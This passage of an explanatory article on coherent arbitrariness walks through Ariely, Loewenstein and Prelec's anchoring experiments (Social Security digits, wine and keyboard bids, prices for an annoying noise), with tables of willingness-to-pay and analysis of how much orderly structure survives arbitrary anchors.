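# Coherent arbitrariness: valuations whose level is set by irrelevant numbers and whose structure stays orderly

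## Level and structure in a set of valuations

In coherent arbitrariness, an irrelevant influence sets the level of someone's valuations, but the relations among those valuations stay orderly. The behavioral economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec named the pattern in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), after finding that digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for ordinary goods. Researchers have since looked for similar patterns in jury awards and in the answers of language models. If an irrelevant number can shift all of someone's prices together, it is less clear that consistent prices are evidence of what people want, as economists usually assume.

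Suppose one person would pay $9 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $12 for a better one, while another would pay $28 and $38 for the same bottles (rounded group averages from the 2003 experiment). The second person's prices are about three times as high, but both people price the better bottle roughly a third above the ordinary one (12/9 is 1.33 and 38/28 is 1.36). Although the ratios alone hardly distinguish the two people, their prices show that only the second would buy the ordinary bottle at $20.

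The level of a set of valuations is how high they are in absolute terms. Their structure is how they relate to each other: which good is worth more, by what ratio, and how value changes with quantity or quality. An anchor is a number that a person or a model considers before giving a numerical answer, and that may pull the answer toward it. In a 1974 demonstration, which Ariely and his coauthors recount, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They asked people whether the number of African nations in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate it. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, although everyone could see that the numbers were random. With prices, the anchoring question is typically "would you buy this for $25?", followed by "what is the most you would pay?"

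### Eliciting a price

Economists use two prices to measure how much people value something. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, defines willingness to pay (WTP) as the most an individual would voluntarily pay to obtain an improvement, and willingness to accept (WTA) as the least the individual would take to forgo it. Experimenters also use WTA for the least someone would take to endure something unpleasant. The EPA's two measures differ in their baseline, which excludes the improvement for WTP and includes it for WTA. Economists expect the two to be nearly equal when the sums are small relative to a household's wealth and the good has substitutes, but the gap can be large for some environmental goods.

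When asked for her WTP, a buyer who thinks her answer will influence the price has a reason to answer low. A take-it-or-leave-it offer avoids this problem but yields little information. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012) point out in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* that a person who accepts an offer at $2 might value the product at $2.01 or at $20. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, published in the 1960s, is meant to recover the exact figure. The buyer states a bid, and then a random device draws a price. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the good at that price. Otherwise, no trade takes place. Her bid therefore affects whether she buys, but not the price.

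Suppose a bottle is worth exactly $12 to her. The table shows what she gains or loses by bidding below, at or above that amount.

| Price drawn | Bid of $8 | Bid of $12 | Bid of $16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | gains $6 | gains $6 | gains $6 |
| $10 | no trade | gains $2 | gains $2 |
| $14 | no trade | no trade | loses $2 |
| $18 | no trade | no trade | no trade |

If the price drawn is $10, the low bid makes her miss a $2 gain, and if it is $14, the high bid makes her pay $2 more than the item is worth to her. Neither misstatement does better than the truth at any price. If the device draws whole-dollar prices from $1 to $20 with equal chances, bidding $8 costs her 30 cents on average and bidding $16 costs her 50 cents. For WTA, the seller names a minimum and sells at the drawn price if it is higher. In experiments with an unpleasant noise, Ariely and colleagues told participants that their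 best strategy was to name the smallest payment they would accept, "not a few pennies more and not a few pennies less".

The argument for truthful bidding assumes a bidder who maximizes expected utility, weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. A person who would also feel disappointed at losing the draw may do better with some other bid. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes a further, practical problem. In a growing body of experiments, stated WTP shifts with the distribution of prices that the device can draw. In one experiment that Berry and colleagues review, 69 people bid repeatedly on a gift certificate for a dozen cookies, and their valuations drifted toward the mean or median of the price distribution. This looks much like anchoring on the procedure itself. The drift need not bias a comparison between groups with different anchors, provided that every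 group faces the same price distribution, as the groups in the first noise experiment did.

More fundamentally, BDM only removes the reason to misreport a value one already has. It does not help a person who has no exact value to report. Ariely and his coauthors suspect that most consumers have a range of acceptable prices for a product and no single figure within it. In their example, a buyer's range runs from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. She could bid $9 or $28 for the average bottle with equal sincerity, and financial incentives for honesty would not push her toward either number.

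### The simplest formula

A short formula captures the contrast between the two wine buyers:

v(x) = k · f(x)

Here v(x) is the price a person gives for good x, f(x) is a number that depends only on the good's qualities, and k is a dollar multiplier shared by all goods in the set. In its simplest form, coherent arbitrariness is the hypothesis that an anchor changes k but not f. Suppose f is 1 for the ordinary wine and 4/3 for the better one. The prices are then $9 and $12 when k is $9, and $28 and about $37 when k is $28, which is close to the $38 in the example.

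The split between k and f is partly a free choice, since a researcher could double every f, halve k and predict the same prices. A single price therefore can't separate them. To see whether prices move together, a researcher needs at least two goods priced under at least two anchors.

The formula could also be wrong. An anchor might instead add a fixed sum to every price. The second buyer, who pays $19 more than the first for the ordinary wine, would then also pay $19 more for the better wine, or $31. This would keep the gap between the two bottles at $3 and bring the ratio of their prices closer to 1, whereas multiplication preserves the ratio and widens the gap to about $10. The wine prices clearly favor multiplication. But two bottles of wine are a small and fairly uniform set, and k could easily differ between wines and computer accessories. The formula would then hold within each category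 but not across them.

### Three grades of structure

Two sets of prices can share more or less structure, and the word "coherent" doesn't specify how much. The least demanding grade is "same order", which means that both people rank the goods alike. Someone who priced the two wines at $28 and $200 would rank them in the same order as the buyer who priced them at $9 and $12, but the two sets of prices would have very little else in common. Scales that record only order are called ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which numbers minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness without implying that the steps are equal. Agreement in order is weak evidence when there are few goods. Two people who ranked a pair of wines by coin toss would agree half the time, whereas two random rankings of six goods would match only once in 720 tries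 on average.

Agreement on ratios is a stricter grade. One person's prices must equal the other's times a constant, just as a length in centimeters is always 2.54 times the length in inches. The formula v(x) = k · f(x) describes this grade. Two people who agree on ratios must also agree on order, but not necessarily the reverse.

The remaining grade, same response to quantity, concerns different amounts of one good. Two people share it if going from one bottle to six multiplies both their prices by the same factor, whether six or smaller. This grade does not rank above same ratios, because people could respond identically to quantity and still disagree about what a keyboard is worth relative to a bottle of wine. Its advantage is that quantity is measured separately from price, in bottles, seconds or lakes, so a researcher can compare the prices with something other than each other.

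People sometimes fail to adjust their valuations for quantity. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which people's willingness to pay to clean one polluted lake in Ontario was statistically indistinguishable from their willingness to pay to clean all the polluted lakes in the province. This insensitivity is strongest when separate groups value the small and large amounts. In another study they describe, people priced two quantities of household goods such as toilet paper, applesauce and tuna fish. The larger quantity drew a higher price whether the same person priced both amounts or separate groups priced one each, but the difference was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both. At least some of the orderly response to quantity therefore seems to come from seeing two quantities together, so a finding about sensitivity to quantity is hard to interpret without knowing which design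 the study used.

### Conventional and substantive arbitrariness

The level of many scales is arbitrary, and one might object that this is true of every scale, so an arbitrary level in valuations is no mystery. The zero of the Celsius scale, for example, does not mark an absence of temperature, so an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30 degrees. Converting to Fahrenheit changes both the zero and the size of the degree without making anything warmer.

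Utility, the number that decision theorists use to represent how desirable an option is to someone, works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays. A traveler likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between going to Bangkok and taking a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam instead gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4 with 1 added (u' = 4u + 1), and both represent the same preferences. Without further assumptions, no option has an absolute utility. This arbitrariness is conventional, because somebody must pick a zero and a unit but the traveler's choices don't depend on which ones are picked.

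A dollar price, unlike a utility, does not depend on the zero and unit of the utility scale. Suppose that owning a bottle of wine would raise a person's utility by 0.6, and that each dollar she spends on other things raises it by 0.05. She should pay up to 0.6/0.05, or $12, for the wine. Now rescale her utilities with u' = 4u + 1. The added 1 drops out because the wine's contribution is a difference between two utilities. The 4 multiplies the contributions of both the wine and the dollar, giving 2.4/0.2, which is still $12. If an anchor moves her WTP from $12 to $38, a change of scale therefore cannot explain the shift.

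The anchor has changed a rate of exchange. EPA describes the value of an environmental improvement as the dollar value of the private goods and services that people would trade for it at market prices. The agency adds that the choice of dollars as the unit "has no theoretical significance", which is correct because a switch from dollars to euros restates every price at once. This does not concede the objection, since an anchor does more than change the unit. It raises the price a person will pay for the wine and leaves the price of bread where it was, so she is now willing to give up three times as much bread, or anything else, for the same bottle. If the better bottle is labeled $20, she should leave it on the shelf if it is worth $12 to her and buy it if it is worth $38. This arbitrariness is substantive because it changes what she has reason to do.

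Ariely and colleagues make much the same distinction when they compare their results with experiments on loudness. People who assign numbers to tones without a reference tone give very different numbers, but the ratios between them are fairly stable. This isn't troubling, because people have no prior idea what a loudness of 100 is. They should, however, know what a dollar is worth in other small pleasures. Ariely and colleagues concede that their results would have been predictable and uninteresting if they had asked for ratings in uninterpreted points instead of dollars.

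### Three questions about attitudes

Attributing an attitude to a person or a system means saying truly that it believes, prefers or values something. For valuations, this involves three questions, and evidence about one may not settle the others.

Preference is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from notions such as "good" or "is desired", which evaluate one item alone. Theorists disagree about what a preference is. Most philosophers, according to the encyclopedia's decision theory entry, think it is a kind of judgment that explains a person's choices. On the revealed preference view, popular among economists, it is just the pattern of choices or dispositions to choose. The same data could justify concluding that an agent prefers A to B on the revealed preference view and leave the question open on the judgment view.

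Whether an agent values A at a given amount is a question about level, and the buyer with ranges of acceptable prices shows that it can be separate from the question of which option she prefers. The encyclopedia's preferences entry describes a way of representing preferences that assigns each option an interval instead of a single number, and counts one option as preferred only if its whole interval lies above the other's. The buyer's ranges, $5 to $30 and $10 to $50, overlap, so by that rule she has no preference between the wines, although she would plainly take the rare one if offered either for free. Her ranking must come from something other than these ranges, presumably from comparing the bottles directly, so she could have a firm preference without having a particular dollar value for either wine.

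In 1962 the economist Gary Becker gave a reason to ask, even about human shoppers, whether an agent values anything at all. He observed that consumers who picked bundles of goods at random from those they could afford would still, as a group, buy less of a good when its price rose.

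## Social security numbers and bids for keyboards and wine

Becker's random shoppers were hypothetical, but Ariely and colleagues used real people in their first experiment. They gave each person an irrelevant number to think about, then looked at how much order remained in the prices people named. The experiment involved only 55 people in one classroom, but it produced the best-known figures on coherent arbitrariness.

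### Borrowing a method from psychology

The method, which Ariely and his coauthors call "an old trick from the experimental psychologists' arsenal", goes back to the wheel of fortune experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45 percent. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it toward a plausible answer, but usually stop too early.

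Chapman and Johnson point out a weakness of the wheel in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (1999). It stopped only at 10 or 65, so a participant who suspected it was rigged might reasonably have taken the number as a hint.

Johnson and Schkade (1989) extended this work from facts to values in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, using simple gambles. They asked people whether their certainty equivalent for a lottery (the sure sum they would find exactly as good as playing it) was above or below some figure, and that figure influenced the certainty equivalents people then stated. This result is more surprising than the one about African countries. Someone who doesn't know the membership of the United Nations may sensibly use any number offered, since the question has a right answer that she doesn't know, but what a lottery is worth to her is not a fact she could look up.

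Chapman and Johnson had already used Social Security numbers as anchors. They asked undergraduates to add 2,000 to the last four digits of their number and read the result as a price, which produced anchors from $20.53 to $118.82. The students then imagined owning a ticket with a 17 percent chance of winning $287.10 and an 83 percent chance of winning $18.51, an average value of about $64. They said whether they would sell it for the anchor price, and then named the lowest price they would take. Among the 47 students in the analysis, each extra dollar in the anchor went with 77 cents more in the selling price (a correlation of 0.45). About a third of them said that the number was informative about their own preference. The correlation was only 0.21 among these students, compared with 0.54 among those who considered the number uninformative, so they don't account for the overall result.

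### The classroom session

The 55 participants were MBA students at MIT's Sloan School, attending the first meeting of a market research course. They saw six products with an average retail price of about $70: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an average wine, a rare wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. The researchers described each product briefly without mentioning its price. According to *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019), the students expected to learn two ways of constructing a demand curve, one from yes/no answers at different random prices and the other from asking people directly for their maximum, so they had an innocent explanation for the procedure that followed.

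Each student turned the last two digits of her Social Security number into a dollar price, so that 34 became $34. She said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay for it. A random device decided whether a sale would depend on the yes/no answer or on the stated maximum. If it chose the maximum, the BDM procedure determined the sale. Nobody could buy more than one product. The students used their own money, so a student whose number ended in 85 and who said yes to the keyboard might have had to pay $85 for it.

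Ariely later retold the session for a general audience in HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*. In his account, Drazen Prelec told the students that the average wine, a 1998 Côtes du Rhône, had 86 points from one wine magazine and that the rare one, a 1996 Hermitage, had 92 from another. The keyboard came with a mouse. When Ariely asked the students afterward whether writing down their digits had influenced their bids, they dismissed the idea. In the HuffPost version the highest bidder won each product, whereas the original paper describes a BDM draw. Bidders who expect to pay what they bid have a reason to bid low, but that alone would not make bids follow Social Security numbers.

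### The prices

Ariely and colleagues sorted the students by their digits and divided them into fifths of about 11 people each. The table gives the average WTP in each fifth. The last two rows give the ratio of the highest fifth's average to the lowest fifth's, and the correlation between digits and WTP across all students.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
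|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $12.82 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $16.18 | $10.64 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $15.82 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $19.27 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $30.00 | $20.64 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
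| Correlation | 0.415 | 0.516 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.319 | 0.419 |

Students whose digits were in the highest fifth would pay between 2.2 times (for chocolates) and 3.5 times (for the keyboard) as much as students in the lowest fifth. Ariely's popular account gives these bids as "216 to 346 percent higher", but those figures are the ratios written as percentages, and the actual increase is 116 to 246 percent. Comparing the extremes leaves out three-fifths of the class, so the split at the median is probably a better summary. Students with above-median digits gave prices 57 to 107 percent higher than the rest, depending on the product. The correlation between digits and price was statistically significant for all six products. Later replications have mostly found weaker effects, and one found none.

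The bids do not rise steadily from one fifth of the students to the next. Students in the middle fifth bid slightly less for both wines and the design book than those in the second. The mean bid for the average wine stayed between $12.55 and $15.45 across the three middle groups, then jumped to $27.91 in the highest. Two students in that group who bid about $84 for the bottle, close to their own digits, could have produced the whole jump. The paper gives no standard deviations for the groups, so it is hard to tell how evenly the anchor affected the students in each one.

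Ariely and colleagues conclude from these results that the students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve personal values" for ordinary products. This seems too strong. A correlation of 0.516 means that the digits account for about 27 percent (0.516 squared) of the variation in what students would pay for the keyboard, and for the design book they account for only 10 percent. Some of the remaining variation may be just as arbitrary, but some presumably reflects real differences in how much people wanted a keyboard. Students who had a rough idea of its value and shifted partway toward the anchor would fit the data as well as students who had no idea at all.

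The anchor did have a large effect on the level of the bids. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2005) that the groups can count as identical in their tastes and their knowledge of wine, because Social Security numbers are assigned at random. This is true only on average. Groups of 11 will differ somewhat by chance, and one might contain more wine drinkers. But the significance tests allow for such differences, and it would be a strange coincidence for chance to favor the same group on all six products.

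### How much of the structure survived

The second table shows how the goods compared with each other within each fifth, using the same averages.

| Last two digits | Keyboard ÷ trackball | Rare ÷ average wine | Order of average prices, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.9 | 1.4 | keyboard, book, rare wine, chocolates, trackball and average wine (tied) |
| Second fifth | 2.3 | 1.6 | keyboard, rare wine, book, average wine, trackball, chocolates |
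| Middle fifth | 2.2 | 1.4 | keyboard, rare wine, book, trackball, average wine, chocolates |
| Fourth fifth | 1.6 | 1.6 | keyboard, rare wine, trackball, book, average wine, chocolates |
| Highest fifth | 2.1 | 1.3 | keyboard, rare wine, book, average wine, trackball, chocolates |

More than 95 percent of the students (at least 53 of the 55) valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. (The 2005 paper reports that all of them priced the fancier wine higher.) The price ratios within each pair were less consistent than this ordering, but they showed no clear trend from low digits to high ones. Every group valued the rare wine at 1.3 to 1.6 times the average one, while the price of either bottle more than tripled from the lowest group to the highest.

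The students had just heard that one wine scored 92 points and the other 86, and that one computer product was a pointing device while the other was a keyboard with a pointing device included. Ariely and colleagues say that the information made it obvious which wine was superior. A student with no interest in wine could have ranked the bottles correctly from the scores. The agreement within pairs is therefore good evidence that the students understood the descriptions and priced accordingly, but weaker evidence that each of them had her own preference between the two bottles, although some surely did.

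Students had no such label to guide comparisons across categories, and the order there is looser. Those in the lowest fifth gave the design book a higher average price than the rare wine, while every other group did the reverse, by margins of $2 to $8. The trackball ranks anywhere from third to tied for last. These differences also shouldn't carry much weight. The book leads the rare wine by only $1.09 in the lowest fifth, and a single student bidding $12 more for the wine would have erased the lead. The second and highest groups rank all six goods identically, even though the highest group's prices are nearly twice as high. The data are compatible with a stable order across categories, obscured by the small samples, and also with an order that is stable only within categories. The 2003 paper claims only that the students knew the relative order within wines and within computer accessories.

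The 2005 paper gives a reason to expect this difference. Valuations should be more coherent when inconsistencies are easier to notice, which happens when there is a numerical scale to go by, the choices are close together in time, and the connection between them is obvious. The two wines met all of these conditions. A book on packaging has no obvious connection to a bottle of Hermitage, so a student could price the book above or below the wine without feeling inconsistent.

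The six products also allow a better test of the formula v(x) = k · f(x) than two bottles of wine do. The average prices of the six products total $67.47 in the lowest fifth and $197.92 in the highest, 2.93 times as much. If the anchor only changed k, each product's average price in the highest fifth should be 2.93 times its price in the lowest. If the anchor instead added a fixed sum to each price, that sum would have to be $21.74.

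| | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by 2.93 | $25 | $47 | $25 | $34 | $38 | $28 |
| Adding $21.74 | $30 | $38 | $30 | $33 | $35 | $31 |
| Actual, highest fifth | $26 | $56 | $28 | $38 | $30 | $21 |

Multiplication does somewhat better than addition, with an average error of about $5 rather than $7. It predicts too little for both wines and both computer products, and too much for the book and the chocolates. A multiplier of a little over 3 for the first four goods and a little over 2 for the other two would fit much better. This difference may be noise, with 11 people in a group, but it is also what we would expect if k varies between categories.

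All these ratios also compare group averages, which can keep a steady ratio even if individuals disagree. One student might bid twice as much for the rare wine as for the average wine, and another only 5 percent more. Only the 95 percent figure describes individuals, and it covers only the order of their bids. By the grades of structure introduced earlier, the experiment establishes same order for each person within two pairs of goods, and something close to same ratios for groups. It did not test the effect of quantity, because everyone priced one unit of each good.

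### The precedent account

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by describing how a person gets from a vague sense of value to an exact price. In their account, a buyer has a range of acceptable prices. She declines if the price is above the range and buys if it is below. If the price falls inside, the range does not determine what she does, but she still has to choose. They call this first decision a "foundational" choice. It becomes one of the precedents she consults when a similar choice comes up.

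In their wine example, the buyer's digits are 25. A price of $25 falls inside her ranges for both the average bottle ($5 to $30) and the rare one ($10 to $50), so she could say yes or no to either. She happens to say that she would buy the average bottle. Someone then asks about the rare bottle at the same price. She has already decided that the average wine is worth at least $25, and she knows that the rare wine is better, so she has to say yes. When she then names her maximum prices, both must be above $25 and the rare wine's must be higher. Her range for the average wine has shrunk from $5–30 to $25–30. Had she said no to the average bottle, it would have shrunk to $5–25, and she could still have given either answer about the rare bottle.

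The authors make three claims on this basis. When no precedent constrains a valuation, irrelevant influences such as anchors will strongly affect the choice. That choice will then unduly influence later choices and values. And any one person's series of choices will look orderly with respect to price, quantity, quality and the like. So someone who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) would never violate it, however arbitrary her first choices were. Her consistency may show only that she has a good memory and dislikes contradicting herself.

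"Coherent Arbitrariness" deliberately leaves open how a person chooses when the price is inside her range and what psychological process produces the anchoring effect, and both gaps matter. Suppose that a group of shoppers all have a range of $5 to $30 for the average wine. They toss a coin to answer whenever a price falls inside that range, then name the midpoint of the range their answer leaves. With an anchor of $25, half say yes and name $27.50, and half say no and name $15, for an average of $21.25. With an anchor of $10, the two prices are $20 and $7.50 and the average is only $13.75, so a remembered coin toss is enough to produce anchoring.

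Real shoppers, however, are presumably more willing to say yes at $10 than at $25. If each shopper had an exact value and answered honestly, and these values were spread evenly from $5 to $30, the yes/no question would only sort them into two groups. Their average price would be $17.50 whatever the anchor was. So the account works only if people say yes too readily at high prices or no too readily at low ones. There is some evidence that people do something similar with factual questions. Chapman and Johnson describe a study by Jacowitz and Kahneman, who set a high anchor that only 15 percent of one group's estimates had exceeded. When they asked a second group whether the true value was above that anchor, far more than 15 percent said it was.

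Precedent has more trouble explaining the effect of anchors outside the range. At $90, every shopper in the example declines the average wine, as she would have done anyway, so she learns nothing new about her price. The average should fall back to $17.50, below the average for an anchor of $25. But the highest fifth of the class, whose digits ran from about 80 to 99, gave the highest average price for all six products. Few of these students can have had a range that reached $80 for a bottle that the class as a whole priced at about $16. Precedent alone can't explain their bids, so something else about the high number must have raised them.

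One possible explanation is insufficient adjustment. Chapman and Johnson's review chapter *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (2000) describes a version in which people adjust from the anchor until they enter the range of plausible values, and stop near its edge. A buyer with a range of $5 to $30 would come down from $90 to just under $30, which is close to the $27.91 in the table. But she would also stop just under $30 if she started from $70, and the fifth of the class with the second-highest digits priced the average wine at only $15.45. Another possible explanation is that a high number brings to mind the features of a product that would justify a high price. Chapman and Johnson's 1999 experiments support this idea. In one of them, students treated the last two digits of their Social Security numbers as a probability and then estimated the chance that a Republican would win the 1996 presidential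 election. Each extra point in the digits was associated with an increase of 0.31 points in the estimate. Among students who first had to write down a reason that contradicted the anchor, the effect fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant.

Whether a high bid reflects a higher opinion of the item may depend on which of these mechanisms is at work. The review chapter says an anchor might act when a person gathers information about the item, when she combines it into a judgment, or when she expresses that judgment on a scale such as dollars. A student with high digits may have thought better of the wine, at least for a few minutes, if the anchor acted at the first stage, but she may have had the same opinion as her classmate and only named a different price if it acted at the last. The classroom prices are compatible with both explanations.

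These results are also compatible with earlier answers having no influence on later ones. Each student considered the same digits for all six products, so the anchor could have affected each price directly. That could make a student's prices high or low together even if she forgot each answer as soon as she gave it. The wine scores could still lead her to price the higher-scored bottle above the other. To show that a first choice shapes later ones, an experimenter has to change the anchor partway through and test whether the first anchor still affects the answers, as Ariely and colleagues did in a later experiment with unpleasant sounds.

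The students had been buying things for years, and most had presumably bought chocolates or wine before, yet the digits still affected their bids. Ariely and colleagues reason that if a precedent set in one purchase carried over to pleasures in general, adults would long ago have accumulated enough precedents to stabilize what they would pay for any pleasure, and the digits should have made little difference. They suspect that precedents are narrow, so that paying $25 for one wine constrains the price of a better wine but perhaps not the choice between that wine and a different kind of good. This would fit the firm order within pairs and the looser order across categories. It would also mean that a person can be consistent wherever she can easily check herself, without having an overall scale for comparing a keyboard, a book and a bottle of wine.

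## Prices for an annoying sound and a poetry reading

The students in the classroom may not have known what a keyboard or a bottle of Hermitage was worth, either to them or to a potential buyer, which would make it less surprising that an arbitrary number influenced their bids. Ariely and colleagues raise this objection themselves. To answer it, they used an unpleasant noise, which nobody could resell and which people could fully understand before pricing it. Participants heard a sample through headphones, then named the smallest payment for which they would listen again. There was no market price to remember, so they had little to base their answer on except how the noise had sounded to them.

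The noise was also practical because plausible prices for it range from a few cents to several dollars, much like those of everyday purchases. Earlier research had also found that repeated exposure barely changes people's sensitivity to such sounds, so an experimenter can offer the same experience many times and see whether practice weakens the anchor.

Journals have since retracted two of Ariely's other papers over concerns about their data. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) describes the more recent retraction, of a 2002 study of deadlines. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) had concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that someone tampered with that study's data or made them up. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened. Neither retraction concerns the noise or poetry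 experiments. In an earlier post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) had found that selective reporting is an unlikely explanation for the 2003 paper's results, but their test uses only the size of the p-values and cannot detect altered data. Independent repeats therefore matter more than usual, and Maniadis, Tufano and List later repeated the first of the noise experiments.

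### Nine prices for one noise

That experiment (Experiment 2 in the 2003 paper) had 132 participants, about half of them MIT undergraduates and most of the others MBA students. They listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream, similar to a broadcast warning signal. Before hearing it, one group read on a screen that they would be asked whether they would repeat the experience for 10 cents. Another group read the same text with 50 cents, and a third group saw no figure.

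Everyone then priced 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise three times each, going either from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest in each round. The BDM procedure settled each of the nine trials, with the computer drawing prices between 5 cents and $1, low ones more often. After each answer, the computer asked whether the participant would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more. If the replies did not fit the stated price, it pointed this out and asked the participant to reconsider. A little of the order in the data therefore came from this check, but only within a single trial.

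| Anchor | Average price asked | Noises heard, out of nine | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 39.8¢ | 4.5 | $2.16 |
| None | 43.9¢ | 4.1 | $2.06 |
| 50 cents | 59.6¢ | 2.8 | $1.53 |

People who had considered 50 cents asked for one and a half times as much as people who had considered 10 cents. The 10-cent anchor made no significant difference compared with no anchor. One reason may be that everyone also saw, on the screen, the prices the computer could draw and how likely each one was. If the likelihoods fell in a straight line from 5 cents to $1, the average draw was about 37 cents, which is close to what the 10-cent and no-anchor groups asked for. The display can't explain why the 50-cent group asked for more, because that group saw it too.

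Because the 50-cent group asked for higher prices, they heard fewer noises and earned 50 to 60 cents less than the others. Whether they were worse off depends on how much they minded the noise, which is hard to tell from prices that an irrelevant number can raise by half.

Practice did not significantly narrow the gap between the groups by the ninth trial, although prices fell between the first and second time through the durations. Participants gained more experience of the noise, but nobody told them what it should be worth, so they had no particular reason to think their prices were too high or too low.

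The average price rose with the length of the noise, from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 and 66 cents for 60. Ariely and colleagues also calculated the ratios between each participant's prices for different durations, and these ratios did not differ significantly between the anchor groups. This is better evidence of structure than the classroom provided, because the ratios come from individuals rather than group averages. By the grades introduced earlier, the three groups showed the same response to quantity. There was also a small but significant interaction between anchor and duration, as one would expect if the anchor multiplies prices instead of adding a fixed sum to them.

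### Ten times as much noise

A participant could have taken the 50 cents as a hint, perhaps about the risk to her hearing. The next experiment, with 90 MIT students, therefore used Social Security numbers as anchors. Each student turned three digits of her number into a price (678 became $6.78) and said whether she would listen to another 300 seconds of the noise for that amount. She then priced 100, 300 and 600 seconds, once each, and the computer drew from prices ten times as high as before. Students with above-median digits asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55. The effect persisted despite the higher stakes and the uninformative anchor.

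The 2003 paper reports that the students used the first three digits of their Social Security numbers, while the later Tom Sawyer paper describes the same experiment with the last three. The difference matters because the first three digits at the time depended on where a person had applied for the number, so they were not random. The students' three-digit numbers ran up to 997, and no Social Security number begins with a 9, so they probably used the last three.

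The order in which students met the durations changed their prices about as much as their digits did.

| Order of durations | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds | Longest ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 | 1.9 |
| Decreasing | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 | 2.6 |

Every student's second price was for the 300-second noise. Students who had just priced 100 seconds asked for $5.56, and those who had just priced 600 seconds asked for $3.65. Ariely and colleagues had predicted something like this, reasoning that a student with little idea what to ask would set her first price near her anchor whatever the duration, then ask for more for a longer noise or less for a shorter one.

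The first prices fit this prediction. Students who began with 600 seconds asked for only 37 percent more than those who began with 100 seconds, although the noise lasted six times as long. By the last trial, when students could compare the noise with two durations they had already priced, the 600-second price was 3.6 times the 100-second price ($7.15 against $2.01). Much of the orderly response to duration therefore came from comparisons within the session, as in the study of toilet paper and applesauce.

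The order of the questions shifted prices by a roughly fixed sum rather than multiplying them. Students in the increasing order asked for $1.77, $1.91 and $1.99 more than the others for the three durations. The formula v(x) = k · f(x) therefore doesn't describe the effect of question order, though it may describe the effect of an anchor on prices for noise.

The relationship between price and duration within each experiment did not hold across the two. In the second experiment, students asked for about $2.90, $4.61 and $6.16 for 100, 300 and 600 seconds, averaged over the two orders. These prices are roughly ten times those for 10, 30 and 60 seconds in the first experiment. Within each experiment, however, six times as much noise only a little more than doubled the price. Prices in the first experiment rose by about 40 percent for each doubling of the time, and at that rate 100 seconds should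 have cost roughly 85 cents, not $2.90.

The drawn prices had grown tenfold along with the durations. They now went up to $10, and the typical anchor was about $5. Students seem to have priced each noise more by whether it was short, medium or long within the range on offer than by its length in seconds. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff, whom Ariely and colleagues quote, suspected that people in valuation studies generally respond to where a quantity falls within the researcher's chosen range, but not to which range it is. If so, everyone in one session can show the "same response to quantity" while the response differs between sessions.

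### Bidding against other people

In an earlier experiment, market forces had roughly halved the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty people have in ignoring what they know when they predict the judgments of the less informed. Ariely and colleagues tested whether an auction would also reduce the effect of anchors. They divided 53 MIT students into eight groups of six to eight people, who bid for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. Some had first considered an anchor of 10 cents and others an anchor of $1. In each of nine rounds, the experimenter wrote all the bids on a board. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and each received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid, so a winner could not raise her payment by bidding higher.

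| Anchor | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | Longest ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.24 | $0.38 | $0.67 | 2.8 |
| $1 | $0.47 | $1.32 | $2.11 | 4.5 |
| High ÷ low anchor | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | |

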